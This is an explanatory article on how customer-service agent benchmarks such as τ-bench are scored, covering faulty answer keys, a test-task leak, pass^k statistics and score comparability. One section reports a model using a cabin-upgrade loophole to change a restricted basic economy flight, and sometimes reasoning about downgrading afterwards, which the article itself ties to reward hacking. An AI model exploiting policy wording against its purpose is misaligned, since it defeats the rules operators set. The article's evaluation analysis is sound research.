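So the same mistake by the simulator lowers the score on some tasks and raises it on others. These effects could cancel out in the average, which would hide the mistake. One remedy is to require evidence of the refusal, for instance with a natural-language assertion that the agent told the customer the ticket was non-refundable. Another is to fix the simulator. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added text to the telecom customer's prompt for its τ²-bench runs because simulated customers were ending conversations incorrectly. That probably made the scores more accurate,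 but it also made them harder to compare with scores from the standard prompt.

### Answer keys that contradict the policy

Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to the answer keys of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. They estimate that the faults limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

| Fault in the key | Example | What happens to an agent that acts correctly |
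|---|---|---|
| It breaks the policy | A $150 certificate for a customer who keeps a delayed flight, when the policy requires a change or cancellation first | It fails |
| It has the wrong details | Tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson when the customer asked for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson | It fails |
| It charges the wrong amount | Payment for two bags that should be free | It fails |
| It allows only one of several good outcomes | One pair of "second-cheapest" flights when two pairs qualify | It passes or fails by luck |
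| It includes unnecessary lookups | Flight searches and a calculation before a change to the baggage | It still passes |
| It puts independent changes in a fixed order | Cancelling one order before another | It still passes |

The first kind is the most damaging because the task's criteria contradict each other. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to follow the policy, but the agent can get the reward only by breaking it. As a result, an agent that hands out certificates too freely scores higher than one that follows the policy. Three of the retail keys have a similar problem because they require exchanging an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option.

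τ-bench compares only the final databases, so the last two rows are not really faults in the reward, and about seven of the 18 retail corrections and two of the 24 airline corrections should not change the score. This helps explain why the estimated limits are higher than you would expect from the number of faults. If all 24 airline faults had blocked success, the limit would have been 52% rather than the estimated 70%.

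Some corrections are debatable too. In one airline task, the customer says that someone has already approved the cancellation by phone. The reservation stays unchanged in the original key but is cancelled in the corrected one. The policy allows most cancellations only on certain grounds, and it's not obvious that an unverified claim of approval should count. In another task, the original key includes cancelling one of two flights on the same day. The correction removes the cancellation because the agent should first ask which flight to cancel. But if the customer answers and the agent cancels the right flight, the database will no longer match the corrected key, unless the new instruction prevents this. A second person should check corrections as carefully as the original keys.

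The corrections probably don't lower the score of an agent that does nothing. Four of them replace an answer key that changes the database with one that doesn't, and another four do the reverse. An agent that stops immediately would still score about 38%, unless some of these tasks also require particular facts in the agent's messages.

Zhu and colleagues had credited τ-bench with verified answer keys and solvable tasks, citing the manual checks that Yao and colleagues described. A few months later, Cuadron and colleagues read the keys themselves and found the faults, which shows that recording on a checklist whether somebody verified the keys can't replace verifying them.

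### A permitted workaround that the key did not foresee

The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows flight changes on other tickets. It also states that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark in late 2025, the model combined these rules and offered to upgrade the customer from basic to ordinary economy and then change the flight. The answer key required a refusal, so the reward was 0.

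Anthropic describes a second workaround, in which the model cancelled the basic economy booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted. The agent in τ-bench's own example offered essentially the same help to Mia Li, whose ticket was less than 24 hours old. The workaround is legitimate if the policy permits the cancellation, but rebooking doesn't excuse a cancellation the policy forbids.

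Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and presents it as creative problem solving, though it adds that such behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model's system card, a longer technical report, is more cautious. It describes a gap between following the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and notes that the model seemed to be motivated by sympathy for customers in distress.

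There is a good case for counting the upgrade as a success, because each step is allowed, the customer agrees to pay the higher fare, and the airline receives it. An agent that refused would have withheld an option that the written policy gives the customer. But the model's reasoning sometimes included the option of moving the customer back to a cheaper cabin afterwards. That is much harder to defend, because the customer could end up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the rule is meant to prevent.

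The benchmark is inconsistent about whether an agent should upgrade a customer's cabin to get around a fare restriction. One of Cuadron and colleagues' corrections gives the rule for basic economy as upgrading to economy before changing the flight, and another has the agent upgrade a customer to business class so that the customer can cancel. Other tasks penalise such upgrades, and an agent cannot tell from its prompt which tasks these are.

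Under the original wording, a reward of 0 for upgrading and moving the flight is weak evidence of whether the agent follows policy. The benchmark's maintainers could accept both outcomes or rewrite the rule. Anthropic found that the workarounds disappeared when the policy included a sentence saying that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification. With that sentence in the prompt, a 0 would be fair. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

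### Test tasks in the agent's prompt

An agent can also score well because it has seen the answers. Yao and colleagues released code that includes a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt contains several example conversations to imitate. Princeton's researchers used this agent for their leaderboard, then found that the file of airline examples contained tasks from the test. They removed all of the agent's results on 8 December 2025.

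*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) says the team found the leak while using Docent, an automated tool for analysing logs of agents' runs. The scores alone would not have revealed it, because a high score from a leaked answer looks the same as any other high score. The fault was in the benchmark's official code, so anyone else who used the same agent and example file would have had the same problem without doing anything wrong.

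An auditor can catch this kind of leak by taking the customer names, reservation numbers and instructions from the test tasks and searching for them in everything the agent receives before the conversation starts. Training data is much harder to check. The τ-bench tasks and answer keys have been public since 2024, and a model's developer may have trained on them by accident. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private for this reason, and note that τ-bench does not do this.

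### How wrong keys distort scores

Suppose a share e of the tasks have wrong keys. If an agent succeeds on a share p of the sound tasks and happens to match a share q of the wrong keys, its measured success rate is

m = (1 − e) × p + e × q.

If 30% of the tasks have wrong answer keys (e = 0.3) and agents never match those keys (q = 0), a perfect agent scores 70%. Agents that succeed on 90% and 80% of the sound tasks score 63% and 56%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 7. The ranking can also change, because q can differ between agents. If the weaker agent matches 40% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it gives out certificates that the policy forbids, it scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%, which is higher than the better agent's 63%.

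Two sets of results suggest this happened in practice. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original and corrected airline tasks, and Anthropic did the same with three Claude models and its own corrections.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cuadron and colleagues* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | +9.2 |
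| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | +33.6 |
| *Anthropic* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models on the original tasks and first on the corrected ones. Each figure in the first group comes from three runs of 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of at least about 4 points, so the models' order on the original tasks could be due to chance. GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected tasks is much too large to be chance, and it did not appear on the original tasks. In retail, where Cuadron and colleagues found proportionally fewer faults, the three models gained only 2.6 to 9.0 points.

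Better answer keys explain only part of the improvement. Correcting keys that limit scores to 70% can add only about 30 points, but GPT-5 gained more. Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote vague instructions, which makes tasks easier for any agent.

In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 70% on the original tasks, about the limit that Cuadron and colleagues had estimated. On the corrected tasks, they were 10 points apart, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost its 7-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1. These comparisons may be biased, because Anthropic found the policy loopholes while studying the behaviour of its own new model. An auditor who looks for faults mainly where one agent fails will tend to make corrections that help that agent. To avoid this, the auditor can review every task, or review tasks without knowing which agents passed or failed.

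Adjusting the score with a formula can't replace repairing the answer keys, because the formula can move the score in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues use BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, to show how developers could report label errors. They estimate the true success rate as μ = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀, where e is the share of labels that are wrong and p₀ is the observed rate. This assumes that recorded successes and recorded failures are equally likely to be wrong. If 30% of the keys are wrong and the observed rate is 70%, the formula gives 58%. But a perfect agent would also score 70% if the wrong keys rejected all its correct work. The wrong airline keys mostly turn successes into failures, so the estimate should be higher than the observed rate.

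### Removing or repairing the faulty tasks

Princeton removed the faulty airline tasks, keeping 26 of the original 50 in the "clean" set on its *Benchmark* page. The other 24 had faults such as wrong passenger details, answer keys that contradicted the policy, ambiguous descriptions, and past dates that made the request impossible. The page cites Cuadron and colleagues, so its matching count of 24 probably doesn't independently confirm theirs. Removing tasks requires less judgment than rewriting them, but with only 26 left, each one is worth almost 4 percentage points. The remaining tasks may also be simpler than the original set, since complicated tasks are more likely to contain mistakes.

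Sierra repaired its tasks in τ³-bench, released in March 2026. According to the repository's README, the release includes more than 75 task fixes, which remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible constraints and add missing fallbacks for the customer. In its announcement, Sierra credits the audit by Amazon, Cuadron and colleagues' company, as well as contributions from Anthropic and others. The announcement doesn't include scores for the same agents before and after the fixes. The earlier comparisons suggest that scores could change a lot in the airline domain and less in retail, but they used different corrections, so they can't establish the size of the effect in τ³-bench.

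A score labelled "airline" can now refer to the original tasks, any of several corrected versions or the 26 clean tasks, so a published score needs the version number next to it. More corrections are likely. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three problems with Princeton's leaderboard that the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed. The paper's authors also thank a contributor who proposed fixes to τ²-bench's checker.

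### Using a language model to judge the tasks

Reading every task by hand is feasible for 165 tasks but not for the thousands that a generator can produce. Koren and colleagues therefore have an LLM judge read the tasks. The judge receives the policy, the task's description, the expected behaviour and, for some measures, the initial database. It produces four measures:

- how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request, from 1 to 10
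- how well the expected behaviour follows the policy, from 1 to 10
- how many policy rules the customer's request would violate, averaged over tasks
- the share of policy rules that at least three tasks would violate

The last two measure how thoroughly a benchmark tests refusals. For example, a request to remove a passenger from a booking tests a rule against changing the number of passengers.

To test the measures, Koren and colleagues generated airline and retail benchmarks with five language models, from GPT-5.4 down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They expected stronger models to write better tasks, and the results matched this expectation in every airline comparison and 92% of retail comparisons. They also deliberately damaged some benchmarks by swapping the expected behaviour between tasks, and the score for fit fell steadily as they swapped more.

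The swapping experiment is the more convincing of the two, because the researchers knew they had made the tasks worse. In the first experiment, a judge that simply preferred longer or more polished writing might have produced the same ranking. But gross mismatches are easier to detect than the faults in τ-bench, where a key might differ from the correct one by a single passenger's name. As a further check, one person rated 50 generated tasks. The Kendall correlation between this person's ratings and the judges' scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, depending on the measure and the judge. At 0.32, the person and the judge put only about two-thirds of the pairs of tasks in the same order, ignoring ties.

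The method gave surprisingly low marks to the airline tasks in τ³-bench, even though they had been repaired. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave them average scores of 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10 for fit with the customer's request, similar to the scores for tasks generated by the weakest Llama models. Koren and colleagues point out that the airline tasks usually specify only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, while the generated tasks describe the agent's conduct step by step. The judges evidently penalised short descriptions, so their scores should not be used to compare benchmarks written in different formats.

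The judge's scores are more useful for choosing which tasks a person should read. In low-scoring generated airline tasks, the researchers found that the expected behaviour included invented stages of the process or forbidden actions, left out a required confirmation, or mishandled compensation. A person would have to fix any of these errors before using the task. The judge reads the tasks without running an agent, so it can't detect a simulated customer who hangs up too soon or an example file that contains the test.

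## Running repeated trials and computing pass^k

One trial per task can't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again, so evaluators run each task several times with the same starting database and the same instructions for the simulated customer.

### At least one success or no failures

Evaluators summarise these trials with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks, and at k = 1 both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

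Pass@k comes from research on writing code. A programmer can have a model write ten versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works, so one success in ten is enough. An airline can't do this with refunds, because it has no answer key for a real customer's request, and nine wrong refunds would do harm even if the tenth was right. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench because customer service needs consistent results.

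Pass@k is still useful to agent developers. An agent that solves a task in 3 of 20 trials can evidently find the solution, and training may make it do so more often.

### Computing both from the same trials

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the trials succeed. There are C(n,k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) ways to choose k of the n trials. Of these groups, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. The estimates for the task are

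pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If there are fewer than k successes, C(c,k) is 0, and likewise for failures. The evaluator needs at least k trials.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average over many repeats of the whole evaluation. If the agent's true chance of success is p and the trials are independent, the chance that any given group of k trials contains only successes is p^k. The pass^k estimate is an average over all such groups, so its expected value is also p^k. The same argument applied to failures gives 1 − (1 − p)^k for pass@k.

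If an agent succeeds in six of eight trials and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four trials, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures, every group of four includes at least one success.

Raising the success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, but this estimate is too high because it amounts to drawing four trials with replacement, so the same success can count more than once. It would be correct if we knew that p was 0.75, but 6/8 is only an estimate of p, and the fourth power enlarges overestimates more than it shrinks underestimates. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain the bias this way in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The table lists what eight trials could produce if p really were 0.75, in which case the true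 pass^4 is 0.32.

| Successes in 8 trials | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 26.7% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 31.1% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 20.8% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 3 or fewer | 2.7% | 0.00 | 0.02 or less |
| Average | | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The naive estimate averages 0.39, almost a quarter too high. Running more trials per task reduces this bias, but adding tasks doesn't remove it, because the estimates for different tasks are biased in the same direction.

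The unbiased estimate is very noisy for a single task. In this example its standard deviation is 0.29, nearly as large as the quantity it estimates, so it is useful only when averaged over many tasks.

### The same average, different agents

Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, while another solves every task half the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%. The first has a pass^4 of 0.5, and the second has a pass^4 of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Pass@4 reverses their order, with 0.5 for the first agent and 0.9375 for the second.

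In general, pass^k is at least as large as the average success rate raised to the power k, and the two are equal only if every task has the same success rate. The relationship is simple for k = 2:

pass^2 = μ² + τ²

Here μ is the average success rate and τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the first agent and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 for the second.

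*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) expresses the same difference with an intraclass correlation, the share of total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. It would be 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

The chance that four customers with different, randomly chosen requests will all get what they need depends only on the average success rate, so it is about 6% for both agents, regardless of their pass^4 scores. But the first agent fails predictably, so a company could find out which requests it can't handle and send those customers to human staff. The agent would then succeed with everyone else. Sorting requests this way wouldn't help the second agent's customers.

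### Why the same task gives different results

In τ-bench, the variation comes mainly from the two language models, which play the agent and the customer, and not from the tools. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely token. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated customer, so the customer worded the same request differently from trial to trial.

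Barres and colleagues ran each τ²-bench task four times at a temperature of 0, and pass^k still fell as k increased. If the models had been fully deterministic, all four trials of a task would have been identical and pass^4 would have equalled the average success rate.

The remaining randomness comes from the hardware and software that run the models. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on the type of processor or on how many other users' requests the server is handling in the same batch. Such a tiny change affects which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a long conversation has many such points, and after one different token the model continues from a different text.

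*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent that had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Both runs used temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the agent then planned to "search for" the relevant code, looked inside a single file, and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to "check" the code, searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

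One study tested agents on 500 coding tasks, using three open models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. It repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each combination's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst repeats. Setting the temperature to 0 made attempts diverge later but didn't make the scores more stable. With one of the programs, it also cut the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 for repeatability may therefore be testing a worse agent than the one customers will use.

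A simulated customer, which coding agents don't have, can add errors as well as variety. Reviewers found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 12% of τ²-bench's retail conversations. If such errors occur at random, a perfect agent would have a success rate (pass^1) of 88% but a pass^4 of 0.88⁴ ≈ 60%. A wrong answer key instead makes a correct agent fail the task in every trial, so it lowers pass^1 and pass^4 by the same amount.

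Technical faults also lower pass^k, and the effect grows with k. If 1% of trials crash for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the evaluator counts them as failures, a perfect agent's pass^20 is about 82%. Evaluators should therefore record crashes separately and rerun those trials.

### From GPT-4o to Thinkingbox

In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly presented this as a sign of fragility. However, pass^8 would have been only about 2% if every task had had the same 61% success rate, so the model must have solved a sizeable minority of the tasks almost every time.

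Barres and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same average success rate on τ²-bench's telecom and airline tasks, about 49% in telecom. Its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k increased, so its telecom failures were spread over more of the tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this with many more trials in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from five mock businesses: a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The set-up and database check are much the same as in τ-bench, but in 30 tasks an LLM judge also checks the agent's last message. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for 10,140 conversations per model.

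| Model | Average success rate | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Unbiased pass^20 | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 13.4% | 17.6% |
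| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 | 7.5% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real example of the two agents with the same average. Their success rates differ by less than a point, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. GPT-6 Astra also never solved 147 tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. A company that can recognise difficult requests in advance might prefer GPT-6 Astra. Someone would still have to read those 147 tasks, because an agent that consistently interprets a rule differently from the answer key will also fail every time.

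The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues used the naive formula. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is 0 for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell models apart on difficult tasks. But the naive formula has a large bias when k equals the number of trials. For a task with a true success rate of 90%, pass^20 is 0.12, while the naive estimate from 20 trials averages 0.26. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241/507, so it appears to come from the unbiased formula. Mixing the two formulas shrinks Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra from two points to less than one.

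Setting k below the number of trials largely avoids the problem with the unbiased formula. With 20 trials and k = 8, a task with 18 successes contributes C(18,8)/C(20,8) ≈ 0.35, while with k = 20 it contributes nothing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sets k equal to the number of trials, so the score is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. This is easy to explain, but the result then depends on how many trials the evaluator ran, and a pass^20 can't be compared with a pass^4.

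Pass@k and pass^k together can also show what training has changed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks with Thinkingbox's reward, which raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training and found no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20, but a more noticeable improvement in pass^k. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

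A similar pattern appears outside Thinkingbox. Princeton's *Key Findings* page reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all the models tested, and low scores on a separate measure of outcome consistency.

### More tasks or more trials

Every score so far is an estimate from a limited number of tasks and trials. For M tasks with n trials each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

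variance = (τ² + w/n) / M

where τ² is again the variance between tasks and w is the average of p × (1 − p), the variance between trials of the same task. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of this variance.

With one trial per task, τ² + w equals μ × (1 − μ). If an agent solves 60% of 50 airline tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from 46% to 74%.

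Running more trials per task reduces only the contribution of w, the variance between trials of the same task. Suppose that half of the total variance comes from differences between tasks (τ²), so that τ² = w = 0.12.

| Tasks | Trials per task | Conversations | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 5.2 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.9 |
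| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

Two hundred conversations about 200 different tasks give a much better estimate of the average success rate than 200 conversations about 50 tasks. But they can't measure consistency, because each task is tried only once and pass^k needs at least k trials of each task.

A common mistake is to treat all the conversations as independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an evaluation with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3.

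The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the requests an agent might receive. People wrote the τ-bench tasks one by one rather than sampling them, so the true uncertainty about other requests is probably larger. If a developer only wants to know how an agent does on these 50 tasks, τ² drops out of the formula and more trials greatly reduce the standard error. In the example, eight trials per task bring it down to 1.7 points.

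Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a developer needs to detect an improvement on a fixed set of tasks. Across their configurations, the score of a single pass through 500 tasks had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need the following number of passes for each of the two agents:

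| Improvement | Passes through 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

Smaller benchmarks need more passes to detect the same improvement. The variance of the score from a single pass is ten times as large with 50 tasks as with 500 of similar difficulty, so with 50 tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 90 passes and a 5-point improvement about 15. Many of the differences that developers report on the airline tasks are too small to detect reliably with the number of trials they ran.

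Evaluators usually compute an interval for pass^k by *bootstrapping* the tasks. They draw M tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, keep all the trials of each one and recalculate the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For GPT-5.4's published pass^20 of 30.6%, Li and colleagues report an interval from 26.7% to 34.5%. With 50 tasks instead of 507, it would be about three times as wide, roughly 18% to 43%. Bootstrapping doesn't correct for the bias of the naive formula, and the unbiased figure of 25.2% lies below the reported interval.

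### After eight successes in a row

If an agent succeeds in all eight trials of a task, its estimated pass^8 is 1 and the usual formula for the standard error gives 0. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't prove the agent will always succeed. An agent with a failure rate of f has a chance of (1 − f)⁸ of succeeding eight times in a row. That chance is still 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

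so at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as about 31%. After 20 successes the limit is 14%.

The 14% limit on the failure rate applies to one task chosen before looking at the results. If Claude Opus 5 failed 14% of the time on each of the 241 tasks that it solved in every trial, it would have solved only about 12 of them in all 20 trials. Its failure rate on most of these tasks must therefore be much lower, but the data don't show which tasks are the exceptions.

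Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when trials are few. They recommend a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible success rates and updates it with each result. If every success rate is equally plausible at the start, eight successes in eight trials give an estimate of 90% rather than 100%. The method helps with single tasks that have few trials, though the estimate then depends partly on the starting assumption.

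### What repeated trials leave out

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k require that one trial doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that earlier attempts must leave nothing behind in the environment. If an evaluator forgot to reset the shop's database after the agent exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard, the order would already be marked "exchange requested" when the second trial began, and even a perfect agent would fail.

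Trials can also share a hidden condition, such as the state of a cache or a particular version of the prompt. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that this makes pass^k higher than it would be with independent trials. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the servers are in a good state and 50% when they are in a bad one, and both states are equally common. Independent trials would give a pass^4 of 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. If all four trials of a task run within the same minute and share a state, pass^4 is (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.36. The paper recommends treating a large gap between these two values as a warning. Differences in difficulty between tasks produce the same gap in a benchmark's average, so the check has to compare trials of the same task, preferably from different days.

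Repeating a task varies the conversation but not the request. The simulator's instructions stay the same, so Mei Davis always wants to return the same water bottle. Li and colleagues' simulated users are always cooperative, and they never misremember a detail or change their minds. An agent that succeeds with such a customer 20 times may fail with an impatient customer who wants the same thing. The result also applies only to the model, prompt, policy and tools that the evaluator tested, so a company that changes any of them needs new trials.

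Pass^k also counts every failure equally. An agent that forgets to mention a tracking number in one of eight trials gets the same score as one that sends a refund to the wrong card in one of eight. Successes count equally too, so an agent that acts without the customer's approval in every trial can still have a perfect pass^8.

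## Comparing agents and reporting scores

Repeated trials show how much an agent's score varies under the same settings. Published scores often come from different settings, so one agent can have two very different scores. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which xAI released in April 2026, succeeded on 67% of the tasks in τ-Voice, a spoken version of τ²-bench. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran the same model on τ-Voice and got 52.1%.

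Both evaluators used 278 tasks, accents and background noise, with GPT-4.1 writing the caller's lines. One known difference is the callers' voices, since Sierra keeps its official voices private and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes generating its own voices from Sierra's public prompts. It is unknown whether this explains the 15-point gap, but anyone who compared Sierra's 67% with another model's score from Artificial Analysis could easily have picked the wrong model.

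### What has to match

Two scores are comparable only if all of the following are the same.

| Setting | Values that evaluators have used |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | τ-bench, τ²-bench, or τ³-bench with its corrected tasks |
| Task set | For retail: 115 tasks in τ-bench, 114 in τ²-bench, 110 in a test by Meta, 50 in τ-Voice 2.0 |
| User simulator | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 |
| Agent program and prompt | The standard prompt, alone or with extra instructions |
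| Reasoning setting | Anything from "minimal" to "xhigh" |
| Step or time limit | 30 actions in τ-bench, 40 minutes per call in τ-Voice 2.0 |
| Trials per task | One, three, four or more |

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists some models at several reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 30.8% on τ-Voice at the minimal setting, 37.4% at medium and 39.8% at high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 26.2% at minimal and 37.7% at high. A score reported without its reasoning setting could therefore differ by about ten points from the same model's score at another setting.

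Differences in the prompt are harder to notice. Riley (2026) reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* that OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 led Grok Voice 3.0 on τ-Voice by 74.5% to 71.6%. (SpaceXSI is the new name of xAI.) According to a note on the leaderboard, GPT-Live-1 had extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to a second model, and its simulated caller ran with a different setting. The other models had the standard prompt and caller. The lead of about three points could come from these differences or from chance.

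Sometimes an evaluator changes the settings on purpose. For τ-Voice 2.0, Artificial Analysis replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.5 as the caller and cut the number of tasks from 278 to 150. It also discards and reruns a call, up to three times, if the caller contradicted its instructions. This removes many failures that were not the agent's fault, but it may also remove some that the agent caused by confusing the caller. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable and charts them separately.

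Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on a computer's command line, uses its version numbers to show when old results no longer count. If the first number changes, evaluators have to rerun their agents. This is a good rule for customer service benchmarks too, because readers can apply it without studying the list of changes.

Websites that collect scores often ignore these differences. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* ranks a telecom score of 88.1% sixth, a score of 87.5% with no domain given seventh, and a retail score of 87.1% eighth. Steel.dev's *tau-bench* mixes results from Sierra's leaderboard, where GPT-5.2 played the customer in spring 2026, with figures from the laboratories' own reports. It lists Gemini 3 Pro at 65.8%, while Sierra's leaderboard lists the same model at about 85% across retail, airline and telecom. One figure may be wrong, or the two may cover different tasks.

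### Retail, airline and telecom in late 2026

Published scores still give a rough picture of performance in the three older domains. The retail and airline figures below are from AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) and *tau2-bench Airline* (2026), both updated in August, and the telecom figures are from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

| Domain | Highest published success rates |
|---|---|
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6, 91.9%; Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91.7%; Claude Opus 4.5, 88.9% |
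| Airline | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, 76.5% |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6, 99.3%; LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, 99.3%; GPT-5.4, 98.9% |

These are not all the newest models. Only 44 of the 282 models that AnotherWrapper tracks have a published retail score, probably in part because laboratories have little reason to report scores on a test where their models come close to the maximum. More recently, in October 2026, Meta reported a retail score of 87.1% for its Muse Glimmer model at high reasoning, averaged over four runs on 110 tasks.

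Telecom no longer separates good agents. Artificial Analysis ran many models itself, and the top three in its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* are JT-35B-Flash at 99.1%, GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. Each of the 114 tasks is worth 0.9 points, so these models differ by less than one task. Measuring consistency doesn't help separate them either, because pass^4 always lies between the average success rate and its fourth power. An agent that succeeds 99.1% of the time must therefore have a pass^4 between 96% and 99%.

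In mid-2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only about half of the telecom tasks. The telecom policy is in effect a repair manual, and an agent that works through it patiently will solve nearly all of them. The scores can't show how much of the improvement comes from general ability and how much from practice on public tasks of this kind.

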